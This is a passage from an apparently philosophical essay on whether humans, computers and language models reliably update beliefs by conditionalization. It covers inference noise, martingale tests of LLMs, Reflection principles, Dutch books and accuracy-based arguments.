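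They then compared people's choices with those of an ideal Bayesian observer with three kinds of random noise added. Sensory noise distorted the perceived angle of the stripes. Response noise affected the final probabilities once, just before the choice. Computational noise entered after every clue, separately for each possible answer, so it built up as the clues arrived. Computational noise alone could explain almost all of the difference between people's choices and the ideal observer's.

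In the alarm example, the correct odds of a fault after the alarm are 10:99, whose natural logarithm is about −2.3. Suppose that combining the prior with the alarm adds such noise to this figure, with a standard deviation of 1. The credence should be 0.092, but about a third of the time it will fall outside the range from 0.04 to 0.22. About 18 percent of the time it will be above 0.2, and the agent will replace a part it should have left running.

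A consistent mistake in the calculation can look like noise when every trial is different. Researchers can separate the two by showing someone exactly the same clues twice, because a person who follows a wrong rule will make the same error both times, while noise will often produce different answers.

Base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to prior probabilities, is a consistent error. Many models of biased updating represent such errors by raising the prior odds and the strength of the evidence to powers:

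posterior odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is a fault than if there isn't. For the alarm, it is 10. In Bayes's theorem, a and b both equal 1. Base-rate neglect corresponds to an a below 1.

| How the agent weighs the prior and the alarm | a | b | Credence after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's theorem | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
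| Underweights the prior | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Ignores the prior | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Underweights both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

An agent that underweights both might be saving effort. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* assumes that holding precise beliefs takes the brain effort, and derives the best belief once that effort is taken into account. In the result, both terms are raised to the same power, 1/(λ + 1), where λ measures the effort. The last row of the table uses λ = 1. On this account the brain is doing as well as it can with limited resources, so a credence of 0.24 wouldn't show a malfunction.

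This theory is somewhat too flexible. As *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* explains, a penalty on precision predicts that people will judge probabilities to be less extreme than they are, as some experiments have found. But when people learn probabilities from their own experience, they tend to underestimate rare events, so their judgements are too extreme. A penalty on unpredictability, rather than precision, predicts this pattern. If researchers can choose a different penalty for each result, a good fit in any one experiment is weak evidence that the brain is saving resources.

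Noise and bias can also occur together. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that most earlier studies compared a perfect Bayesian with someone using a rule of thumb, and left out people who follow Bayes's theorem imprecisely. It recommends testing all four combinations of strategy (Bayesian or rule of thumb) and execution (precise or imprecise). Otherwise, a researcher could mistake a noisy Bayesian for someone who never used the theorem.

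Whether the noise is a malfunction depends on the standard. Healthy brains are always noisy, so an inference disturbed by noise is normal for a brain, even though it departs from conditionalization. A stroke, however, makes a brain work worse than it did before.

People also seem to overlook this noise in themselves. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which people judged the average angle of a set of striped patterns. The researchers conclude that people allow for noise in what they see but are unaware of the noise they add when they combine what they see.

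### Do language models update by Bayes's theorem?

Researchers can test whether a language model behaves like a Bayesian agent without knowing its prior, because an agent that conditionalizes can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. For example, before a check, the healthy alarm agent gives the alarm a 0.0981 chance of ringing. Its credence in a fault would be 0.092 if the alarm rings and 0.001 if it stays silent. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.01, the agent's credence before the check. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

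*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests models of that time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for the martingale property. Each model was given a series of random outcomes and asked to generate more, and it failed if its predictions drifted as it did so. With sequences of zeros and ones, most models passed when the generated series was half as long as the original, although GPT-4 failed in some settings. When the generated series was longer, the models clearly failed. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed even in short series. The GPT models also failed when the outcomes were described in ordinary language.

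Passing this test proves less than failing it. A system that never changes its credence passes, though it learns nothing. The alarm agent also passes if it lost its prior before the test began, because an agent that starts at 0.5 expects its credence to average 0.5 afterwards. It fails if it loses its prior during the test. Its credence would then start at 0.01 and end at 0.91 after an alarm or 0.099 after silence, which average about 0.18 when weighted by how often each occurs.

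A language model that fails such a test usually hasn't malfunctioned. The departures appeared in several models and followed a pattern, which faulty chips would be unlikely to cause. Training rewarded these networks for predicting text and evidently produced a rule that resembles conditionalization in some situations but not in others.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that language models started with biased expectations about coins but revised them in a roughly Bayesian way as they saw more flips. The models resemble the damaged alarm agent, except that they learned their poor prior from training text rather than having a better one erased.

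Further training can reduce such departures. Linlu Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), trained models to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian program that inferred people's preferences from their choices, and the models became better at revising their own predictions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also uses training to bring models closer to Bayes' rule. Training changes a network's weights but doesn't repair its chips, so an error that training removes was probably caused by the rule the network had learned.

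### Comparing the sizes of the errors

No single scale covers all of these results, because researchers counted different things.

| System | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in Meta's data centres | Devices that silently miscalculate | About 1 in 1,000 |
| GPUs training models at ByteDance | Incidents detected | 1 per 1.9 million GPU-hours |
| GPUs already known to be defective | Replays that went wrong | From 1 in 100 million to all of them |
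| Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | Requests sent to the wrong servers | 16% |
| People combining several clues | Share of their departure from the Bayesian ideal that noise in inference explains | Almost all |
| Language models in 2024 | Martingale test on longer series | Clear departures |

More frequent failures don't necessarily cause larger errors. A healthy processor almost never miscalculates, but when a faulty one does, the answer can be wrong by any amount, so the alarm agent could end up with any credence. Noise in a person's reasoning affects every inference, but the large errors it causes are much rarer than the small ones. Biases and learned rules also affect every inference of the relevant kind. The errors they cause can be large, as the step from 0.09 to 0.91 shows, but are predictable once someone has measured them.

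When an AI system built on a language model fails to conditionalize, then, a faulty chip is probably not the reason. A bug in the software that runs the model is more likely, at least during an incident like Anthropic's. In most cases the simplest explanation is that the network never learned the rule. Someone estimating the chance that such a system will conditionalize tomorrow would learn much more from testing how it responds to evidence than from its hardware's failure rate.

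These causes also need different checks. Averaging a person's repeated answers cancels much of the noise. Running the same calculation on a second chip reveals a fault in the first, and running the same model on another company's chips can expose a compiler bug. None of these checks would reveal a poor rule that a network has learned, because every copy of the network will give the same wrong answer.

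## Should an agent give some probability to its own failure to update?

About one data-centre processor in a thousand silently miscalculates, so an engineer who knows this will give some probability to the alarm agent running on a faulty one. The agent could use the same figure to judge its own reliability. Neth argues that rational agents should be modest in this way and not be certain that they will conditionalize.

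### The case for modesty

Whether an agent will conditionalize tomorrow is an empirical question, and Neth thinks rationality should not require certainty about the answers to empirical questions. A person can't rule out having a stroke before tomorrow. Someone who knows the psychology of judgement also can't easily rule out committing the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that a fair coin is due to land tails after landing heads. Many people commit it, and most of us can probably remember doing so.

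A computer can reason from failure rates, but it needs something like David Lewis's Principal Principle to turn a rate into a credence. On this principle, an agent who knows the chance of an event, and has no more direct evidence about whether it occurs, should have a credence equal to that chance. An agent that knows it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running on a bad processor should therefore have a credence of 0.001 that it is running on one. There seems to be no reason for an agent to apply this principle to dice and radioactive atoms but not to its own memory.

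An immodest agent, which gives zero probability to its own failure to update, can never come to doubt that it will conditionalize as long as it does so. Suppose a modest agent starts with a credence of one in a million that a bad memory cell will spoil its next update. A diagnostic test flags 99 percent of bad cells and 0.01 percent of good ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a bad cell by 9,900. One flag raises the agent's credence to about 1 percent, and a second, independent flag raises it to about 99 percent. An immodest agent starts at zero and stays there after any number of flags, because 9,900 times zero is zero. Neth finds this unreasonable, since an agent could easily learn something that ought to worry it, such as that it has just taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy.

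Many Bayesians guard against this kind of stubbornness with regularity, the principle that an agent should have positive credence in every consistent possibility. Regularity implies modesty, because an agent can, without contradiction, learn something and then fail to conditionalize on it.

Subjective Bayesians will object that these arguments all rely on extra constraints on an agent's initial credences. They think the probability axioms are the only constraint, and the axioms allow an agent to be certain that it will conditionalize. Neth replies that the axioms don't require this certainty either, so a subjective Bayesian has no reason to build it into the theory of rational agents. This reply is enough to show that results like Good's theorem on free information need an extra assumption, which is Neth's aim, but it doesn't show that an agent with this certainty is irrational.

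None of this casts doubt on conditionalization as a norm. An agent can be required to conditionalize without being required to be certain that it will, because people are not always required to be certain of doing what they ought to do. For example, people ought to keep their promises, but someone with a long record of breaking them ought not to be certain of keeping the next one.

Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, suggests that even an agent whose thinking is perfect might be uncertain that it is. Imagine two agents with the same type of memory cell, the same test results and the same manual, which gives a failure rate of one in a million. One agent's cell is about to fail, but the other agent has no evidence that its own cell is the good one.

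### When to trust a future credence

A modest agent has to decide how far to trust its later self. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational agent trusts it completely. His principle, Reflection, is

p(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r

where p stands for the agent's credences now. If the agent doesn't know what its later credence will be, Reflection makes its present credence the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. An alarm agent that is certain of conditionalizing satisfies this, just as it passes the martingale test.

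Christensen's 1991 counterexample is an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone certain that they will take LSQ this evening knows that their later credence in being able to fly will be 0.99. Reflection requires them to adopt that credence now.

William Talbott's counterexample, also from 1991, involves ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you expect that you will eventually forget this and remember only that you have spaghetti about one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1. It would be foolish to lower your credence to 0.1 now, with the plate in front of you.

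The alarm agent is in a similar position if it thinks it may lose its prior. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to losing the prior before the next check. Its later credence will average 0.01 if the prior survives and about 0.18 if it doesn't, so the agent expects a later credence of about 0.027. It shouldn't raise its present credence to 0.027, because a failed memory cell isn't evidence of a fault in the part.

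Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, keeps the principle but limits when it applies. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent should defer to its later credence if it is certain that it will conditionalize and that whatever it takes as evidence will be true. This follows from the probability axioms, given a few idealising assumptions, such as that the agent knows its own present credences. The spaghetti case fails the first condition, and LSQ fails one or the other, depending on how the drug works. But few agents are certain that they will keep conditionalizing, so Qualified Reflection does not apply to most agents.

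For everyone else, Briggs derives a correction. Let R be the proposition that the agent's later credence in A will be r. R could come true in several ways, each with different evidence. Call them W1, W2 and so on. The expected error D is the average gap between r and the credence that A deserves, by the agent's present lights, in each of them:

D = the sum, over every W, of p(W given R) × [r − p(A given W)]

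The probabilities p(W given R) add up to 1, so the first term in the bracket contributes exactly r. The second term contributes p(A given R), because averaging the probability of A over all the ways in which R could be true gives the probability of A given R. So D = r − p(A given R), and therefore

p(A given R) = r − D

Under Distorted Reflection, the agent takes the credence it expects to have and subtracts the amount by which it expects that credence to be too high.

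Briggs applies it to Persi, a magician from an example by Patrick Maher. Persi is so persuasive that if he tells you a coin landed heads, you will be certain that it did. You now think there is a 90 percent chance that he knows the result and a 10 percent chance that he is guessing. If he says heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. D is therefore 0.05, and if you learn today that you will be certain of heads, your probability for heads should rise only to 0.95.

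Now suppose that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, but you will believe him either way. Nine times in ten your certainty will be justified, and one time in ten it will be too high by 0.5, so D is still 0.05. A small error that is sure to happen requires the same correction as a one-in-ten chance of an error ten times as large.

In the alarm example, the correction depends on which credence the agent expects to have. Suppose that losing the prior is the only thing that can go wrong:

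- If the agent learns that its credence tomorrow will be 0.092, it can trust this completely, because only a healthy agent that has heard the alarm arrives there.
- If it learns that its credence will be 0.099, it should infer that the alarm will stay silent and that its prior will be gone. D is 0.098, and the right credence today is 0.001.
- If it learns that its credence will be 0.909, it should infer that the alarm will ring and that its prior will be gone. D is 0.817, and the right credence today is 0.092.

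These corrections are the same whether the agent thinks its chance of losing its prior is one in ten or one in a billion. Even a generally reliable agent can have good reason to distrust a particular credence.

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, so it doesn't determine how much an agent should distrust itself. The agent has to supply the probabilities. D can be close to zero even for a very unreliable agent, if it expects to err upwards as much as downwards. The agent then comes close to satisfying Reflection, but Briggs calls this "something of a lucky evidential coincidence".

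### A sure loss of eight cents

Conditionalization and Reflection both have Dutch book arguments behind them, which rely on bets that guarantee a loss. The argument for conditionalization is due to David Lewis. Suppose a bookmaker knows that the alarm agent will lose its prior just before the next check, and so will have a credence of 0.909 in a fault if the alarm rings. She takes three steps:

1. Before the check, she buys from the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the part is faulty. She pays 9.2 cents, which matches the agent's credence in a fault given that the alarm rings. If the alarm stays silent, they cancel the sale.
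2. Also before the check, they bet on the alarm. The agent wins 73.7 cents if it rings and loses 8 cents if it doesn't, which is fair at the agent's credence of 0.0981 that it will ring.
3. If the alarm rings, she sells the agent an identical ticket for 90.9 cents, which the damaged agent considers fair.

| Agent's gain or loss in cents | Alarm rings, part faulty | Alarm rings, part sound | Alarm silent |
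|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold before the check | −90.8 | +9.2 | 0 |
| Bet on the alarm | +73.7 | +73.7 | −8.0 |
| Ticket bought after the alarm | +9.1 | −90.9 | 0 |
| Total | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |

When the alarm rings, the agent pays 90.9 cents for something it sold for 9.2 cents, a loss of 81.7 cents. The bet on the alarm spreads this loss over every outcome, so the agent loses about 8 cents (0.0981 × 81.7) whether or not the alarm rings. If the agent's credence after the alarm were going to be too low instead of too high, the bookmaker could still profit by swapping sides on all three bets.

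Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent who foresees the sure loss will refuse the first bets. Briggs finds Brian Skyrms's reply compelling. The argument has a more serious limit when a malfunction causes the error.

### Errors that a bookmaker can't predict

The bookmaker had to know before the check which way the agent would err. Rescorla lists this knowledge among the argument's assumptions in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. If a flipped bit might either raise or lower the prior, the bookmaker lacks this knowledge.

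Suppose she makes the same two bets before the check, the alarm rings, and the agent's credence turns out to be 0.01. She can still sell the agent a ticket to cancel the first one, but only for 1 cent. The agent has then received 9.2 cents, paid 1 cent and won 73.7 cents on the alarm, so it is about 82 cents ahead whatever state the part is in.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, reach a similar conclusion about an evil neurosurgeon who secretly interferes with someone's brain. A bookmaker might profit from the damage, but the victim could not have foreseen it, so the victim's loss isn't "sure" in the relevant sense.

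A bookmaker can't always find bets that guarantee a loss for an agent who fails to conditionalize. In *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew points out that the standard Dutch book argument assumes Deterministic Updating, which means that the agent's plan or disposition allows exactly one new set of credences for each piece of evidence. His counterexample is a meteorologist who asks a friend whether a hurricane has hit Florida. If it has, conditionalization would make her 75 percent confident that it hit Panama City and 25 percent confident that it hit Pensacola. Her own rule allows her to move either to 70 and 30 or to 80 and 20, and it departs from conditionalization in a similar way if the hurricane hit elsewhere. She will never conditionalize, but no bookmaker can guarantee her a loss, because the credences that conditionalization prescribes lie between the ones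 she might adopt.

Without Deterministic Updating, the argument is very weak. Pettigrew proves that any new credences that make the agent certain of its evidence belong to some rule that a bookmaker can't exploit. Even 0.909 after the alarm qualifies, because a rule could allow both 0.909 and 0.05, and 0.092 lies between them. An agent that may malfunction at random doesn't update deterministically, so it can't dismiss this result as a technicality.

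*Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (Pettigrew, 2020) proves a more general result that can be used to test whether a bookmaker can exploit an agent. If the agent's present credences are a weighted average of all the sets of credences it might end up with, with a positive weight on each, no bookmaker can exploit it. If they are a weighted average only when some sets have zero weight, a bookmaker can find bets on which the agent may lose and can't gain. If they aren't a weighted average of those sets at all, a bookmaker can guarantee that the agent loses. The table applies this test to an alarm agent that always conditionalizes when the alarm is silent, and to bets on the part and the alarm.

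| Possible credences in a fault after the alarm | What a bookmaker can arrange |
|---|---|
| 0.909 | A sure loss |
| 0.092 or 0.909 | A possible loss with no possible gain |
| 0.01, 0.092 or 0.909 | Neither |

How often the agent fails doesn't matter here. A one-in-a-trillion chance of erring upwards puts an agent in the second row, while an agent that often errs wildly in both directions is in the third.

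Random errors are still harmful, since an agent with a credence of 0.909 replaces a part it should have left alone. Repeated mistakes like this are expensive even if nobody could have planned to profit from them. Dutch books detect only predictable patterns of error, so they are a poor measure of an agent's reliability.

### Is self-doubt a kind of incoherence?

Van Fraassen's Dutch book for Reflection has the same three steps, with the agent's later credence in place of the alarm. An agent might give a one-in-a-thousand chance to losing its prior. Its credence that it will end up with a credence of 0.909 in a fault is then about one in 10,000. The bookmaker buys a ticket on a fault from the agent for 9.2 cents, and they agree to cancel the sale unless the agent's credence ends up at 0.909. They also bet on whether it will. If it does, the bookmaker sells the agent an identical ticket for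 90.9 cents.

The agent loses about 0.008 cents in every case, even if its memory works perfectly. The amount is tiny, but if any guaranteed loss is a sign of incoherence, then this kind of modesty is incoherent.

Briggs answers by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that they hold contradictory beliefs is only self-doubting, because that belief could be true. Briggs determines which of the two a Dutch book reveals by holding fixed the bets the agent actually made and asking what those bets would have paid in other possible situations.

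Suppose the modest agent's memory works, so that only the first two bets take place. Those bets would have won it about 91 cents if it had lost its prior, the alarm had rung and the part had been sound. Because the bets don't lose money in every possible situation, they reveal only self-doubt. In the Dutch book for conditionalization, Briggs assumes that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, so if the alarm was silent, only situations with a silent alarm count. The agent loses in all of them, so that book reveals incoherence. Self-doubt needn't be a defect, and an agent facing memory loss ought to have some.

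Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that this test is too strict. Suppose the spaghetti eater only suspects that she will forget her dinner, but will know her own credence when the time comes, perhaps by seeing how she responds to a bet. Her later credence is then part of her evidence, so the test considers only situations in which she has that credence. She loses money in all of them, so the test classifies her as incoherent. Yet she differs from Briggs's self-doubting agent only in having more self-knowledge.

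In correspondence that Mahtani quotes, Briggs accepted this result. On this view, a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize, and it is "not good enough to end up having conditionalized by sheer luck". Mahtani responds with the example of a spectator at a chess game who hears from a master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator works through the moves quickly and correctly identifies the player, but isn't quite certain that she reasoned correctly. It seems wrong to call her incoherent for admitting that she might have made a mistake.

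Mahtani concludes that the two Dutch books either both succeed or both fail. Mahtani's later paper, *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, offers a new account of coherence. On this account, the Dutch book for Reflection fails, and it remains open whether the one for conditionalization succeeds.

Rescorla seems to separate the two better, by asking what the bookmaker must know. To carry out van Fraassen's plan, she has to know the agent's later credence. If the agent loses its prior and she doesn't notice, she won't offer the last ticket, and the agent may leave with the 91 cents. Nobody has infallible access to another agent's credences, or even to their own, so the loss isn't sure.

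Rescorla also proves that an agent that always conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss even if it violates Reflection. The proof applies when the agent becomes certain of one cell of its evidence partition, rightly or wrongly. It would cover an agent that conditionalizes correctly but worries about its arithmetic. It doesn't cover memory loss or the threat of it, so it leaves the cases of the spaghetti dinner and the lost prior unsettled.

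According to Zollman and Dorst, it matters a lot whether an agent can learn its own credences by watching itself act. An alarm agent about to pay 90.9 cents for a ticket might notice that it would do this only if it had lost its prior, and correct itself. An agent that can make this check has little excuse for continuing to violate Reflection. But if random noise affects how credences lead to actions, an agent's behaviour is only a rough guide to its credences. The usual notion of a sure loss then no longer applies, because even an agent with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails might, by chance, refuse the bets that would have guaranteed it a loss.

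### Can a faulty agent be ideally rational?

Miller takes the stricter view that an agent with an uncorrected hardware fault is not ideally rational. He criticises an argument that Christensen gave in 1991. Suppose a husband and wife have different credences about the weather and share a bank account. A bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit by betting with both of them, but this doesn't show that either is irrational. Christensen thought that an agent whose credences change over time is like such a couple, so bets made at different times don't show irrationality either.

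Miller accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. An arithmetic mistake can expose an agent to an ordinary Dutch book, in which it makes all the bets at once, and Christensen agrees that ordinary Dutch books reveal irrationality. In Miller's view, ordinary Dutch books, Dutch books over time and disagreements all result from uncorrected faults, so there is no principled reason to count only ordinary Dutch books against an agent.

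He makes no exception for forgetting. An ideally rational agent has a credence in every proposition, so it must have enough memory to store all those credences. It needn't remember what dinner tasted like, but it must keep the credence it had at the time. If it has to reconstruct that credence from what it usually eats, its hardware has failed.

One step in this argument is doubtful. Miller says that an uncorrected fault in an agent's credences always exposes it to an ordinary Dutch book, because the fault changes one credence and leaves related ones as they were. The lost prior is a counterexample, because the damaged alarm agent works out its other credences from the wrong figure of 0.5, which makes them consistent with one another. A bookmaker who made all her bets at one time therefore couldn't exploit them.

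An agent can also suspect a fault it doesn't have, so Miller's conclusion about faulty agents doesn't directly rule out modesty. But Miller expects ideally rational agents to satisfy Reflection, and an agent that gives some credence to losing its prior will usually violate Reflection. A computer with perfect hardware and an honest estimate of its own failure rate would then fall short of the ideal. Physical agents could meet the ideal only if they couldn't fail, didn't know they might, or happened to expect their errors to cancel out.

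The choice between these views determines which theorems apply to physical agents. If rationality requires immodesty, theorems that assume immodesty cover all rational agents, but almost no physical agent that knows its own failure rate counts as rational. If rationality allows modesty, those theorems need immodesty as an extra premise and may fail without it. As an example, Neth mentions Lederman, who used doubts about whether people will conditionalize to construct counterexamples to Robert Aumann's claim that rational agents can't "agree to disagree".

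The choice also affects what an agent should do when it suspects a fault. Miller doesn't hold people to his strict ideal, and thinks someone who suspects a problem with their own reasoning should decline to bet. The alarm agent can't follow this advice, because doing nothing leaves the machine running, which amounts to betting that the part is sound. If the agent is modest, it can work out today that a credence of 0.909 tomorrow would be a sign that it had lost its prior, and ask someone to check its memory before it replaces the part.

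## Which rule should an agent plan to follow if it may fail to carry the plan out?

An agent that admits it may malfunction can choose in advance, while it still works, how it will respond to later evidence. The standard advice is to plan to conditionalize. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave an influential argument for this in 2006, based on accuracy instead of Dutch books. Philosophers disagree about whether the argument holds for an agent that expects to carry out the plan badly.

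### Why conditionalization scores best

A credence is accurate if it is close to 1 in a true proposition or close to 0 in a false one. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error. A credence of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the proposition is true and 0.81 if it is false. An agent whose own credence is r can work out the squared error it should expect from any credence x:

r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = r(1 − r) + (x − r)²

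The right-hand side is smallest when x equals r, so the agent expects a smaller error from its own credence than from any other number. A measure with this property is called strictly proper. Plain distance from the truth is not strictly proper, because an agent with a credence of 0.092 would expect an error of 0.167 if it kept that credence and only 0.092 if it lowered the credence to 0. It would therefore have a reason to change its credence without new evidence.

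Greaves and Wallace's proof applies strict propriety to each thing the agent might learn. In the alarm example, the credence that the agent adopts after a ring matters only if the alarm rings. The agent's current credence in a fault given a ring is 0.092, so adopting 0.092 after a ring has the lowest expected error. The same reasoning gives 0.001 for silence. Conditionalization gives both of these credences, so no other rule that depends only on the evidence has a lower expected error. The expected squared error of conditionalization is about 0.0092, compared with 0.0099 for ignoring the alarm and 0.083 for starting from an even split.

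Schoenfield (2018), in *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence*, states two conditions for the proof. The agent must be certain that exactly one of the propositions it might learn is true, and that whatever it learns will be true. Greaves and Wallace also consider only rules they call available. This restriction excludes the rule "be certain of every truth", which would do better than conditionalization but requires information the agent doesn't have.

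The proof concerns what the agent should plan before the evidence arrives. To conclude that the agent should then follow the plan, we need a premise that Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, calls Follow-Through: if an agent ought to plan to update by some rule, it ought to update by that rule when the evidence comes. This premise isn't obvious, because once the alarm has rung, the agent knows something that its earlier credences didn't reflect, and it may wonder why it should still use those credences to judge what is accurate.

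Strict propriety can't settle this, because an agent will expect its new credence to be the most accurate, whatever that credence is. The damaged alarm agent, at 0.909, expects a squared error of about 0.08 from its own credence and about 0.75 from the correct 0.092. A healthy agent, at 0.092, expects the smaller error from 0.092 and the larger from 0.909. Without Follow-Through or something like it, the accuracy argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the healthy agent's assessment.

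### The oxygen-starved pilot

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well one is handling one's evidence. In Schoenfield's example, a pilot named Aisha wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her dials and maps strongly support one answer, but finding it takes a complicated calculation. She does it and correctly concludes that she has enough. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, sometimes without the victim noticing.

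Schoenfield supposes that pilots at this altitude are right half the time. Suppose instead that they reason soundly 60 percent of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that sound reasoning always leads to a credence of 0.99 in the truth, and unsound reasoning to a credence of 0.99 in the falsehood.

Conditionalization requires Aisha to ignore the altitude. The day before the flight, her credence that she will have enough fuel, given these dial readings, is 0.99. It is still 0.99 given the same readings and that she will be hypoxic, because hypoxia doesn't affect how much fuel she has. Steadfasters accept this result, but calibrationists think her credence in her answer should match her expected reliability, which here is 0.6.

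David Christensen suggested a way for calibrationists to keep conditionalization. Perhaps Aisha learns "I am impaired now", which bears on her answer in a way that a third-person report about Monday's pilot doesn't. Schoenfield replies that the accuracy calculation takes place on Sunday, when Aisha isn't impaired. It depends on how likely she is, on Sunday, to have enough fuel if she is going to learn this on Monday, and that is still 0.99. Topey thinks that Schoenfield's formula mishandles evidence about what is true "now", so this reply is open to dispute.

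If Aisha could be sure of reasoning soundly, trusting her answer would have a squared error of only 0.0001. With her actual reliability, the expected errors are:

- planning to trust her reasoning: 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.99² ≈ 0.39
- planning to hold 0.6 in her answer: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A credence of 0.6 in her answer has the lowest error of any fixed credence, since by the earlier formula a credence of x adds (x − 0.6)² to the error. A credence of 0.5, which ignores the calculation, has an error of only 0.25. Pilots would have to be right about 75 percent of the time for a credence of 0.99 in their answers to have a lower error than a credence of 0.5.

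The figure of 0.39 depends on a prediction about Aisha's psychology. She might plan to trust her reasoning, realise in the air that she can't tell whether it is sound, and settle on 0.5. If so, planning to trust her reasoning would have an expected error of 0.25, barely worse than planning to hold 0.6. Schoenfield also assumes that hypoxia doesn't stop a pilot from calibrating. This seems reasonable for a simple instruction but wouldn't hold if the hypoxia were severe.

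### The best plan to follow and the best plan to make

Schoenfield had already introduced two standards for judging such plans in *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015). They can be illustrated with a perfectly rational designer who knows nothing yet about the world and has to program a robot's responses to evidence. If the robot will adopt whatever credences the program specifies, the designer should choose the best plan to follow, which is the one whose recommended credences she expects to be most accurate. If the robot may fail to carry out the program, she should choose the best plan to make, which is the one she expects to result in the most accurate credences after allowing for failures.

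People already think this way when they give directions. The quickest route to the station may run through back alleys, but a confused stranger who tries to take it will probably get lost and miss the train, so it is better to describe the longer, simpler route. Similarly, trusting her reasoning would be best for Aisha if she carried that plan out, but calibrating is the better plan to make because she may fail to do so.

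Robert Steel reaches a similar view in *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It*, which is about disagreement between people who are equally good at judging the evidence. He argues that trying to respond to some of the evidence in such cases is predictably bad for one's accuracy, so one should ignore that evidence and move towards the other person's view. Topey reports that Steel also says someone should avoid trying to conditionalize if they have excellent evidence that they will fail and that the results will be bad.

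Neither of them needs to say that rationality can require only what an agent is able to do. Schoenfield thinks wishful thinking is irrational even in people who know they can't help it. A demanding plan fails her standard only if some other plan has better expected results.

Judging plans by their results has an odd consequence. Suppose Aisha could take a pill that would give her whatever credence the dials alone support. She should take it, because it would almost certainly make her more accurate. But calibrationists say that her total evidence, which includes the altitude, supports 0.6. So she would prefer the credence that part of her evidence supports to the one that all of it supports.

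A worse problem is that the standard may permit an agent to hold a belief that its evidence rules out. If God promised to make all the agent's other beliefs true in return for one such belief, the best plan to make would seem to include it. Schoenfield notes that similar objections apply to accuracy arguments in general, and suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous between the two standards.

### Topey's reply

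Topey argues that replacing one standard with the other never changes which rule counts as rational. In Topey's sense, a rule is available to an agent only if the agent can reasonably be sure that it will follow the rule if it commits to it. Greaves and Wallace treat every rule that depends only on the evidence as available because their agents have no cognitive limits and know it. In Neth's terms, those agents are immodest.

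For an available rule, planning to follow it and following it have the same expected accuracy, because the agent expects to succeed. The two standards therefore rank all available rules in the same order. Planning to follow an unavailable rule cannot do better than planning to follow the best available one. An agent that tries to follow an unavailable rule must expect to end up doing something, and Topey describes that something as another rule, which may involve chance. This other rule is available, since the agent can follow it by trying to follow the unavailable one, so it cannot do better than the best available rule.

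The pilot case shows how this works. The table gives the expected squared error of three plans for two pilots.

| Credence the pilot plans to have in her answer | Pilot certain that she reasons soundly | Pilot who expects to reason soundly 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the pilot who is certain of her reasoning, giving 0.99 to the truth is the best plan both to follow and to make. The other pilot can't count on doing this, so that rule isn't available to her. If she tries, she will in effect follow a lottery that gives 0.99 to the truth six times in ten and to the falsehood four times in ten. Putting 0.6 on her answer is also a lottery, but it is the best plan by both standards. The standards seem to conflict only if we take the best plan to follow from the middle column and the best plan to make from the last.

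The arithmetic supports Topey. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an agent can commit to whatever it will end up doing. Aisha can bring about the lottery with an error of 0.39, but nobody would ordinarily plan to be almost certain of a falsehood about four times in ten. Calling this a "plan" stretches the word's usual meaning, but it doesn't change the ranking, because under the best-plan-to-make standard the attempt is evaluated by the same results.

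The dispute is then about how far to idealise. Topey reads Steel as not idealising at all, and argues that Schoenfield must idealise to some extent because she counts unavoidable wishful thinking as irrational. Topey agrees with Christensen that even a perfect reasoner might doubt itself, and infers that some rules might be unavailable to it, though probably not conditionalization. The last column is the relevant one for a physical agent that knows its failure rate. Greaves and Wallace's proof applies to that agent only if the agent can be sure it will conditionalize when it tries.

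### Rules that an agent will foreseeably follow badly

Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, drop the requirement that a plan be available. They let an agent plan anything, and they judge each plan by the credences it would probably lead to. In one of their examples, someone is waiting in a café for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. The person waiting always recognises the friend, but guesses when it is a stranger, and half the time takes the stranger for the friend.

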